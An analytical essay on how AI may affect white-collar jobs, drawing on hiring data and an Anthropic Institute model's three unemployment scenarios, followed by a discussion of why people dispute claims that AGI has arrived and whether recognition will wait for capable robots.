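Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described something like the third row in May 2026. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that part grows until it fills people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Amodei was invoking the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. In the original example, more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

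The lawyer keeps a full-time job only if demand rises tenfold when the price falls by 85 percent. Demand would have to grow by about 1.2 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. Korinek and colleagues assume it grows by only about half a percent, though they note that estimates vary widely. On that assumption, the company would order about 410 reviews a year and need a lawyer for only a quarter of full-time hours.

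The same AI could therefore increase employment in one occupation and nearly eliminate it in another. Companies have long lists of software they would like to have if programming were cheaper, but they need only one set of annual accounts. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, says in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that employers may "decide to take the savings".

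A company can save money with AI without dismissing anyone. It can wait until a lawyer leaves and not hire a replacement, so AI will probably reduce hiring before it causes layoffs.

### What the employment data show

American offices have been hiring less. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. It describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The researchers estimate that the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. The researchers say the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

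The size of the gap depends heavily on the years used for the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, used 2015 to 2019, when employment in these sectors grew by a steady 1.9 percent a year, and got a gap twice as large. The longer period gives a smaller gap because it includes the financial crisis, which lowers the trend. An earlier paper, *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, criticised this kind of calculation in general, because job growth before the pandemic was unusually fast while unemployment was falling, and that could not have continued forever.

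The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it began too early for AI to be the main cause at first. AI agents still failed nearly all freelance projects in October 2025. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, as the heads of Meta and Salesforce admitted. Quartz (2026) reports that white-collar job postings fell by 35.8 percent between early 2023 and early 2025. The Burning Glass researchers mention the end of the hiring boom and higher interest rates as possible causes. AI is a more plausible explanation for weak hiring in 2026, but nobody has separated that part of the gap from the rest.

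Comparing industries gives a better clue. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is small. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of postings, a drop of this size would leave them at 18.4 to 19.4 percent. Technology companies use a lot of AI but also hired heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out the older explanation.

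Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, was more reassuring in July 2026. After reviewing 18 months of the company's research, he wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. He also found that unemployment had not risen more in occupations where people were using Claude to automate many tasks than in other occupations. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

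McCrory and the Burning Glass researchers could both be right, because unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of missing hires. The official US survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job isn't assigned to any occupation, and one who takes work in a café counts as employed. If companies stopped hiring junior analysts but laid no one off, unemployment among analysts might not rise.

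Studies of young workers are therefore more informative. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites their work as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. This comparison rules out causes that affect all young people equally, but a slump in one large exposed occupation, such as programming, could still produce much of the result.

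*Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that postings for beginner software developers fell by 27 percent in four years while pay for senior developers jumped. Employers may also be changing junior jobs instead of abolishing them. The accounting and consulting firm PwC found that they now ask for more in entry-level roles (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*), which leaves graduates without experience in much the same position as if the jobs had been abolished.

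AI could also lower wages without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in occupations where people used AI heavily, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok conclude that companies keep the gains from AI by holding down pay. However, the wage effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and they found none among top earners. If AI were taking over well-paid office work, we would expect nearly the opposite pattern, so something else may explain part of the result. For example, wages for low-paid work had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and that growth had to slow at some point.

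### Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs

These effects are far smaller than those Amodei has warned about. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years.

His forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 percent a month into that period, so the early end of the forecast was wrong, but it may still prove right in the later years. The forecast is also hard to refute because he said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability.

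Amodei's later statements differ, but they are compatible if they describe different stages of automation. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he made his remark about the remaining 10 percent of a job, and in June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". People can move into the last tenth of a job while AI can't do it, but not once AI can do that part too.

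### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek, McCrory and their colleagues built a model for the Anthropic Institute that shows how much AI it would take to produce unemployment that high. The model divides American workers into two groups, and AI affects only the tasks of those in cognitive occupations. These occupations include management, professional, sales and office jobs, and they employ 62 percent of workers. The group is much broader than office work because it includes teachers, nurses and shop assistants.

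The calculation multiplies the share of all work tasks that AI affects by how often people use AI for them. In the middle scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by 2030, and people use it for them 40 percent of the time. AI is therefore involved in 12 percent of all work, or about 19 percent of cognitive work.

The next step is output. Each time people use AI, productivity on that piece of work rises by about 57 percent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale of the model. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so the gain in productivity for the whole economy is roughly

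0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that, 8.3 percent, because AI makes investment more profitable and companies add computers and other capital.

Wages and jobs depend on who does the work. In the middle scenario, AI does three quarters of the affected work by itself and helps a person with the rest. One new task appears for people for every four that AI takes over, but employers still need fewer cognitive workers. Employers would keep more of them if wages in those occupations fell to their new level immediately. In the model, wages close only half the gap to that level each year, so employers lay people off. Those people look for jobs in other occupations, where their experience counts for less, and unemployment rises while they search.

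| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
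| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. In that scenario, AI does 90 percent of the affected work without a person, no new tasks appear, and the economy grows by 15.4 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios and say none can be ruled out today.

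Nearly all the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027. So McCrory's July 2026 statement that he saw no significant effect is what one would expect in any of them, including the one where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030.

The table also shows how much slow adoption matters. Suppose AI could do all cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of all tasks, by 2030, but people used it only 20 percent of the time, as in the modest scenario. AI would then be involved in about 12 percent of all work, the same as in the substantial scenario. The effect on jobs could still be larger if AI did more of that work alone. But an AI that met most non-physical definitions of AGI would not, by itself, produce the extreme scenario.

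The weakness is that Korinek and colleagues choose the rate of adoption instead of deriving it from its causes. Their starting point of 10 percent for mid-2026 is a rough adjustment of the census figures, and the 2030 values are assumptions. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answer was that by 2030 people would use AI for 40 percent of the work it could do, the same as in the substantial scenario. The survey is a useful record of expectations, but we can't infer from it how quickly companies will change.

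Unemployment also depends on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, 24 percent would be unemployed. Most of the damage could therefore come through lower wages, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

The model leaves out two things that could make the result worse. One is that unemployed people spend less, which would cause other people to lose their jobs. The other is progress in robotics, which is the main reason the model stops at 2030. The 34 percent rise in other wages depends on electricians and cleaners remaining scarce, so capable robots would remove much of it.

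### Would a complete remote worker remove the delay?

Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end jobs, because a technology passes through four stages, each at its own pace: invention, the making of useful products, early adoption and the adaptation of whole organisations. An impressive test score shows progress in the first stage. Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rearranged their buildings and machines around it, which took decades.

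In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites data on early use of generative AI showing that about 40 percent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The model's starting values give a similar result for mid-2026. If AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it for a tenth of them, it is involved in 1.4 percent of all work.

Narayanan thinks jobs will change radically, and he allows that self-improving AI could eventually break the historical pattern. His claim is about how quickly jobs will change, and the evidence so far supports it. But all of that evidence comes from AI that people had to supervise and fit into their work.

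People who expect faster change reply that the delays come mostly from fitting a tool into an office designed for people. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would already fit. It would get an email account, read the handbook, join calls and ask colleagues questions. Companies can bring in a remote contractor in weeks instead of years. Nobody would have to redesign the approval process, because the AI could wait for the finance department's approval as other employees do. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* warns that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor".

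The reply is strong on data access and redesign but weaker on trust. If a company replaces 500 employees with copies of one model, all 500 copies may misread the same clause, so it has more reason to test first than when it hires one contractor. Licensing rules would still apply, and staff would probably resist a replacement more than a tool. Once an AI supplier had enough results to know how often its system makes mistakes, it could speed up adoption by agreeing to pay for them, as an insurer does.

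Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work showed that no current system is close to a complete remote worker. Narayanan's argument is therefore the better guide to the next year or two, while the reply to it matters more once such a system exists.

Even then, a company that wanted to avoid layoffs would shrink gradually. In the Anthropic Institute's model, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times. If employers replaced none of them, employment would fall by 7 percent a year and reach the extreme scenario's loss of 21.5 percent in a little over three years. A single company would shrink faster, since the model leaves out people who move directly to another employer. A start-up, though, could use AI for most of its office work from the first day and charge less. Its older competitors might then have to choose between layoffs and losing customers.

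## Will people withhold the name AGI until machines do physical work?

Some people will withhold the name AGI until machines do physical work, but most people who withhold it probably have other main reasons. In September 2026 two technology executives said that AGI had arrived, and critics quickly disagreed. Of ten published objections, none was that the AI couldn't do physical work. The critics were mostly experts, though, and no published poll appears to have asked the public whether AGI needs a body.

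The argument that recognition will wait for robots has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will match most people at office work before robots match them at physical work.
2. People judge machines partly by what they see machines do around them.
3. Physical work is easier to see than office work.
4. Most people will therefore not accept that AGI exists until robots are a common sight.

The first premise is likely true, since robots still fail at laundry while AI completes two in five freelance projects. The other two premises are about psychology and have much less evidence behind them.

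### Three different reasons to wait

Someone who says "it isn't AGI until it can fix my tap" may define AGI to include physical work. They may believe that nothing can be truly intelligent without a body. Or they may be unimpressed by abilities they haven't seen for themselves.

Suppose, using invented dates, that AI can do all office work by 2029, robots can do most physical work by 2036, and robots are common in homes by 2040. A person whose definition of AGI includes physical work would accept it in 2036, when it met that definition. A person whose definition is based on office work, but who won't believe AGI has arrived until robots are common in homes, would accept it in 2040, eleven years after it met that definition. Only the second person is slow to recognise AGI. The first, like anyone who thinks intelligence requires a body, would say AGI did not exist before 2036.

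### When physical work is part of the definition

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (2026), by the AI consultant Alan Thompson, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average person and can act on the physical world through a body. The countdown is a percentage based on Thompson's judgement. It rose from 94 percent in July 2025 to 98 percent a year later, and he awarded three of the four added points for progress in robotics.

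The latest point was for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a whole humanoid. It succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, so Thompson doesn't yet count assembling IKEA furniture as done. If a robot had a 36 percent chance of driving each of eight screws and couldn't retry, it would drive all eight about once in 3,500 attempts. The last two points could take much longer than the previous two.

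Thompson also keeps a checklist for superintelligence, which he updates more often than the countdown because AI keeps making new discoveries. By these standards, a machine could reason better than every scientist and still not count as AGI because it can't assemble a bookcase. The standards are consistent, but they make the term nearly useless to anyone who wants to know about office work.

Physical tasks have been part of the idea of AGI since at least 1970. That year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and tell jokes but also grease a car and have a fight. So people who won't call a machine AGI until it can do physical work aren't necessarily changing the standard.

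According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 article that almost nobody noticed, and a group of researchers reinvented it a few years later at Shane Legg's suggestion. In March 2026, Gubrud applied the term without waiting for machines to do physical work: "I invented the term, and I say we have achieved AGI."

### Does intelligence need a body?

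Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta before founding his own company, has long argued that text contains too little information about how the world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. The child learns from this data that a cup pushed off a table will fall, long before the child can explain why.

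LeCun wants AI to learn from the physical world by training on video and other sensory data until it can predict what will happen next. A system could do this without hands. If he is right, today's models may lack something that office work also needs, such as a good sense of cause and effect. A capable robot would be evidence that AI had acquired what was missing, but there could be other evidence.

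A reader disagreed with Thompson, pointing out that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Thompson replied that Hawking had first moved normally for more than twenty years, and may have needed that experience for his physics. He added that intelligence includes coping with new situations, including physical ones, and that children's IQ tests involve handling blocks and toys.

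The reply about Hawking's early life is the best of these, but it supports only the claim that a mind needs a body while it is learning. AI learns from what billions of people with bodies have written and filmed, and nobody knows how much of their experience it can pick up that way. The point about new situations puts physical work back into the definition of AGI. Psychologists use the blocks to find out how a child reasons, and they wouldn't conclude that a child with paralysed hands can't reason.

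AI has already achieved more without a body than one would expect if a body were essential. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and check the proof. Neither model has ever poured water, but a proof about fluids doesn't require that skill, and robot tests suggest that AI is still bad at physical tasks like judging how far to tilt a jug.

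### Are robots really easier to see?

People now see AI on screens much more than in robots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. Very few can have watched a humanoid robot at work. But people don't see AI doing a whole job, because a reconciled ledger looks the same whether a person or an AI reconciled it.

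YouGov found in July 2026 that people who use AI a lot are more likely than others to say it reasons better than humans. They were impressed by what AI did on a screen. The finding fits the premise that people judge by what they see, although people who think highly of AI may also use it more.

Visible physical work hasn't been enough to convince the public that AGI exists either. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and robot vacuum cleaners have been in homes for more than twenty years. Both are narrow machines, so a robot that could cook, clean and fix the tap might have a much greater effect.

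If people need to see such robots before they recognize AGI, recognition could come very late. At the production rates assumed earlier, makers would need almost seven years to build ten million capable robots. Even if every one went to an American home, only about one home in 13 would have one. People would also see robots in shops, at work and in videos, so the delay could be shorter, but the public would still be convinced later than the date of the first capable robot.

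### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day say this model began it. The case for AGI was largely about office work. Brockman was especially impressed by how quickly the model filled out forms and worked through spreadsheets, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

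Three days later Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, but did not define it. Huang heads Nvidia, which makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. He had made the same claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang thought it could, but noted that Fridman "didn't say forever".

Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and rules by trial and error. Six months earlier the best models had scored about 1 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. It also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels.

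The test's makers called Astra meaningful progress but did not accept this as proof of AGI. AGI Society notes their warning that even a perfect score wouldn't prove it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that the test measures one part of intelligence and that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to test against.

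Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and pointed to Huang's financial interest. Roytburg (2026) spoke to two others for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The economist Basil Halperin said he had asked Astra's predecessor to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The stock analyst Gil Luria said that the idea of AI building a billion-dollar company would remain hypothetical until such a company existed.

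Two veterans of AGI research doubted Astra's mental abilities. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. The costs of the game test support him. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testing Astra at its highest setting cost $26,098, while people received about $12.78 for each game they tried. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it lacked a creative spark.

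Others tried to assess all the evidence. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) called Astra "proto-AGI" because it had not shown human-level ability across real life, open-ended invention or most valuable work. Huxiu's columnist objected that Astra's scores depended heavily on the software around it and that its reliability fell sharply under stricter standards.

| Main objection | Who made it | Number |
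|---|---|---|
| No definition, or not enough evidence | Marcus, Johnson, ARC Prize | 3 |
| Missing abilities | Walsh, Goertzel, Bauschard | 3 |
| Too much supervision or too many errors | Halperin, Huxiu's columnist | 2 |
| Inefficient learning | Bach | 1 |
| No billion-dollar company | Luria | 1 |
| No physical work | Nobody | 0 |

Walsh was talking about cognitive abilities, even though his eight-year-old can also tie shoelaces. Bauschard's "real life" might include housework, but he didn't mention robots. People who already accept AGI didn't wait for robots. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had arrived with language models, because the models could do things that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

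The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because critics who can point to mistakes in office work don't need to mention physical tasks. The September dispute shows only that they could reject the claim without raising physical work. If AI becomes reliable at office work and critics then object that it can't do physical work, the argument that physical tasks will delay recognition of AGI will look much stronger than it does now.

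### Tests that need a body

AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test of AGI. Several of the older proposals do require a body:

| Proposed test | What the machine must do | Does it need a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Pass as a person in conversation | No |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain | No |
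| Psychometric testing | Do well on tests designed for people | Only where people handle objects |
| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve problems with whatever is in a room | A simulated one may be enough |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Yes |
| Robot student test | Attend university and earn a degree | Yes, unless the degree is online |
| Employment test | Do the jobs that people do | For many jobs |

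Astra has almost certainly not passed the coffee test, since its successor scored zero at handling objects in workplace scenes that included making milk tea. Anyone who expects AGI to pass everything on this list has to wait for robots. But someone could just as well pick the imitation game and conclude that AGI came years ago, so the list can't show which standard the public will choose.

The society also included a newer test from Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They proposed ten tasks and said that a system able to do eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, learning a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-quality screenplay. None is a physical job, so Marcus, one of the best-known sceptics of AGI claims, would accept a machine without a body if it could do eight of them.

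### Other reasons for doubt

AI's uneven abilities may be the simplest explanation for people's reluctance to call it AGI. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 41.4 percent on ordinary business workflows. People rarely meet someone who excels at research mathematics but can't reliably handle an invoice, so when an AI fails at routine office work, they doubt its mathematical ability too.

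Unreliability also matters more to users than to people who read test scores. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50 percent success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80 percent. It also describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Such failures would give the shop's customers a good reason to doubt AGI, regardless of whether machines could do physical work.

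Many people haven't seen much change in their own lives either. Only 18 percent of Americans told Rainie and Anderson in May 2026 that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45 percent expected it to within five years. Unemployment was also low in the summer of 2026. Karpathy has suggested that AGI may blend into existing economic growth without a visible turning point, in which case people waiting for a sudden change could never see one.

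Investors have more reason than most people to notice AGI early. If they expected it to make the economy grow much faster, companies would want to borrow more and households would save less, so interest rates would rise. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they hardly moved when Astra came out. Roytburg cites a study by MIT economists Andrews and Farboodi, which found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

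This is useful evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong. They can also read a company's accounts without seeing robots at home, so a lack of visible robots can't easily explain their doubts. But bond yields also depend on inflation, government debt and fear, so a small fall is weak evidence of what investors think of any one model.

Distrust of AI companies is another plausible cause. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 to 39 percent in a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". People who distrust these companies would also distrust their robot demonstrations.

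People also tend to stop thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. Musser writes that AI researchers redrew the boundary between machines and humans after computers learned chess, Go and conversation. The consulting firm Forrester accuses independent experts of doing this again by moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says Astra meets criteria the firm published 13 months earlier.

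Forrester is right that an Oscar-quality screenplay is a strange requirement for matching a well-educated adult, since hardly any well-educated adults could write one. But Forrester's own standard is strangely low. Its "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is nearly the opposite of general. Marcus's standards have also changed less than Forrester suggests. Marcus had already written in an earlier essay, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that AI lacked flexibility, generality and reliability, none of which requires superhuman ability.

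These explanations lead to different predictions about two possible futures:

| Why people withhold the name | Accept AGI if office AI is reliable but robots are rare? | Accept AGI if robots are common but office AI is unreliable? |
|---|---|---|
| They need to see robots | No | Yes |
| Their definition includes physical work | No | No |
| AI is uneven or unreliable | Yes | No |
| Daily life and jobs haven't changed | Once they change | Once they change |
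| They distrust AI companies | If outsiders confirm it | If outsiders confirm it |
| They stop calling solved tasks intelligent | No | No |

In late 2026 office AI is unreliable and robots are rare, so every row predicts the doubt we observe. The published objections best support the rows on uneven ability and unreliability. If the last row is correct, robots might not end the argument, because the public could decide that physical tasks such as folding laundry never took much intelligence either.

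### What the public thinks

Many Americans may have thought AGI had arrived even before Astra existed. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, surveyed about 3,500 Americans between 2021 and 2023. According to a secondhand report in BroBible, which cites New Scientist, 30 percent believed that AGI able to perform any task a human can already existed. "Any task" would include fixing a tap, which no machine could do, so many of them were probably responding to the general idea of clever AI.

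The same project's forecasts suggest that people weren't using the term as researchers do. In 2023, according to the Sentience Institute, the median respondent expected AGI in two years, by 2025, but human-level AI in five. If AGI means doing everything a human can do, it shouldn't come before human-level AI, so the public seems to have had something easier in mind.

In July 2026, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI's thinking with the average person's, without using the term AGI. Thirty-three percent said AI was better, 25 percent said it was about the same and 29 percent said it was worse. So 58 percent thought AI was at least as good as the average person, at a time when almost nobody had a robot that could cook. Respondents rated AI lowest on creativity, where 25 percent favoured AI and 37 percent favoured people.

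That result counts against a simple version of the recognition argument, since most people can evidently credit a machine with intelligence even if it works only on a screen. But thinking as well as an average person isn't the same as being AGI, and someone could answer yes to YouGov's question but still deny that a machine is AGI because it can't wash dishes. None of these surveys asked what people would need to see before calling a machine AGI.

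An experiment could test this. A pollster would divide people at random into four groups and give each group a different description of the near future:

| Group | Office AI | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| A | As reliable as a good employee | Can't do most physical jobs |
| B | As reliable as a good employee | Can do most physical jobs, but only in laboratories |
| C | As reliable as a good employee | Do physical jobs in homes and shops nearby |
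| D | Makes frequent mistakes | Do physical jobs in homes and shops nearby |

Everyone would then say whether AI in that future was as generally intelligent as people, and whether they would call it AGI. If far more people said yes in group B than in group A, that would mean that what robots can do affects people's answers even when they don't see robots at work. A large increase from B to C would mean that people need to see robots at work. If far more people said yes in C than in D, reliability in the office would matter as well. With 400 people in each group, the pollster would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between any two groups.

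People are poor at predicting how they would react to a future they have only read about, so the pollster should also ask a new sample the plain question every year. If acceptance rose along with office AI in 2027 and 2028, before robots became common, that would be better evidence against the recognition argument than responses to any imagined scenario.

### What late recognition would change

The AGI label has mattered most directly in contracts. Microsoft's early agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to the company's technology but excluded AGI, so a declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft a great deal. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.

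Other companies can avoid the problem by tying contract terms to dates or measured results. A buyer of accounting software could agree to pay more once the error rate falls below one in 1,000. If the increase instead took effect "upon the arrival of AGI", the two sides might argue about whether the software has to do physical tasks such as making coffee.

Late recognition of AGI would probably not stop the public from supporting regulation, since people evidently want rules for AI without first agreeing that AGI exists. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73 percent were concerned about a threat to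 human survival.

Withholding the name AGI is dangerous if a government is saving certain measures for AGI's arrival. In the Anthropic Institute's most extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed at the start of 2030, without any contribution from robots. A government that planned to expand unemployment insurance or retraining "when AGI arrives", and waited for capable robots as proof, could miss the whole crisis. It would do better to tie the money to the unemployment figures it already collects every month.

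Schools and workers can't wait for agreement either. Bauschard argues that AI can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI. A student considering accounting needs to know how well AI will do accounts in five years, and will learn little from a debate about whether it counts as AGI. If the public accepted in 2028 that AGI had arrived because AI could do office work, an electrician might wrongly conclude that every job was about to end, even though robots were still years from being able to wire a house.

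If investors recognized AGI and came to expect growth to be five percentage points higher, Halperin's rule implies that real interest rates would rise by about five points, possibly before the growth arrived. A government whose debt equalled a year's national output would eventually pay an extra 5 percent of that output in interest every year. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, but interest rates could rise first. Families renewing their mortgages would pay more too, even if they had no contact with robots.
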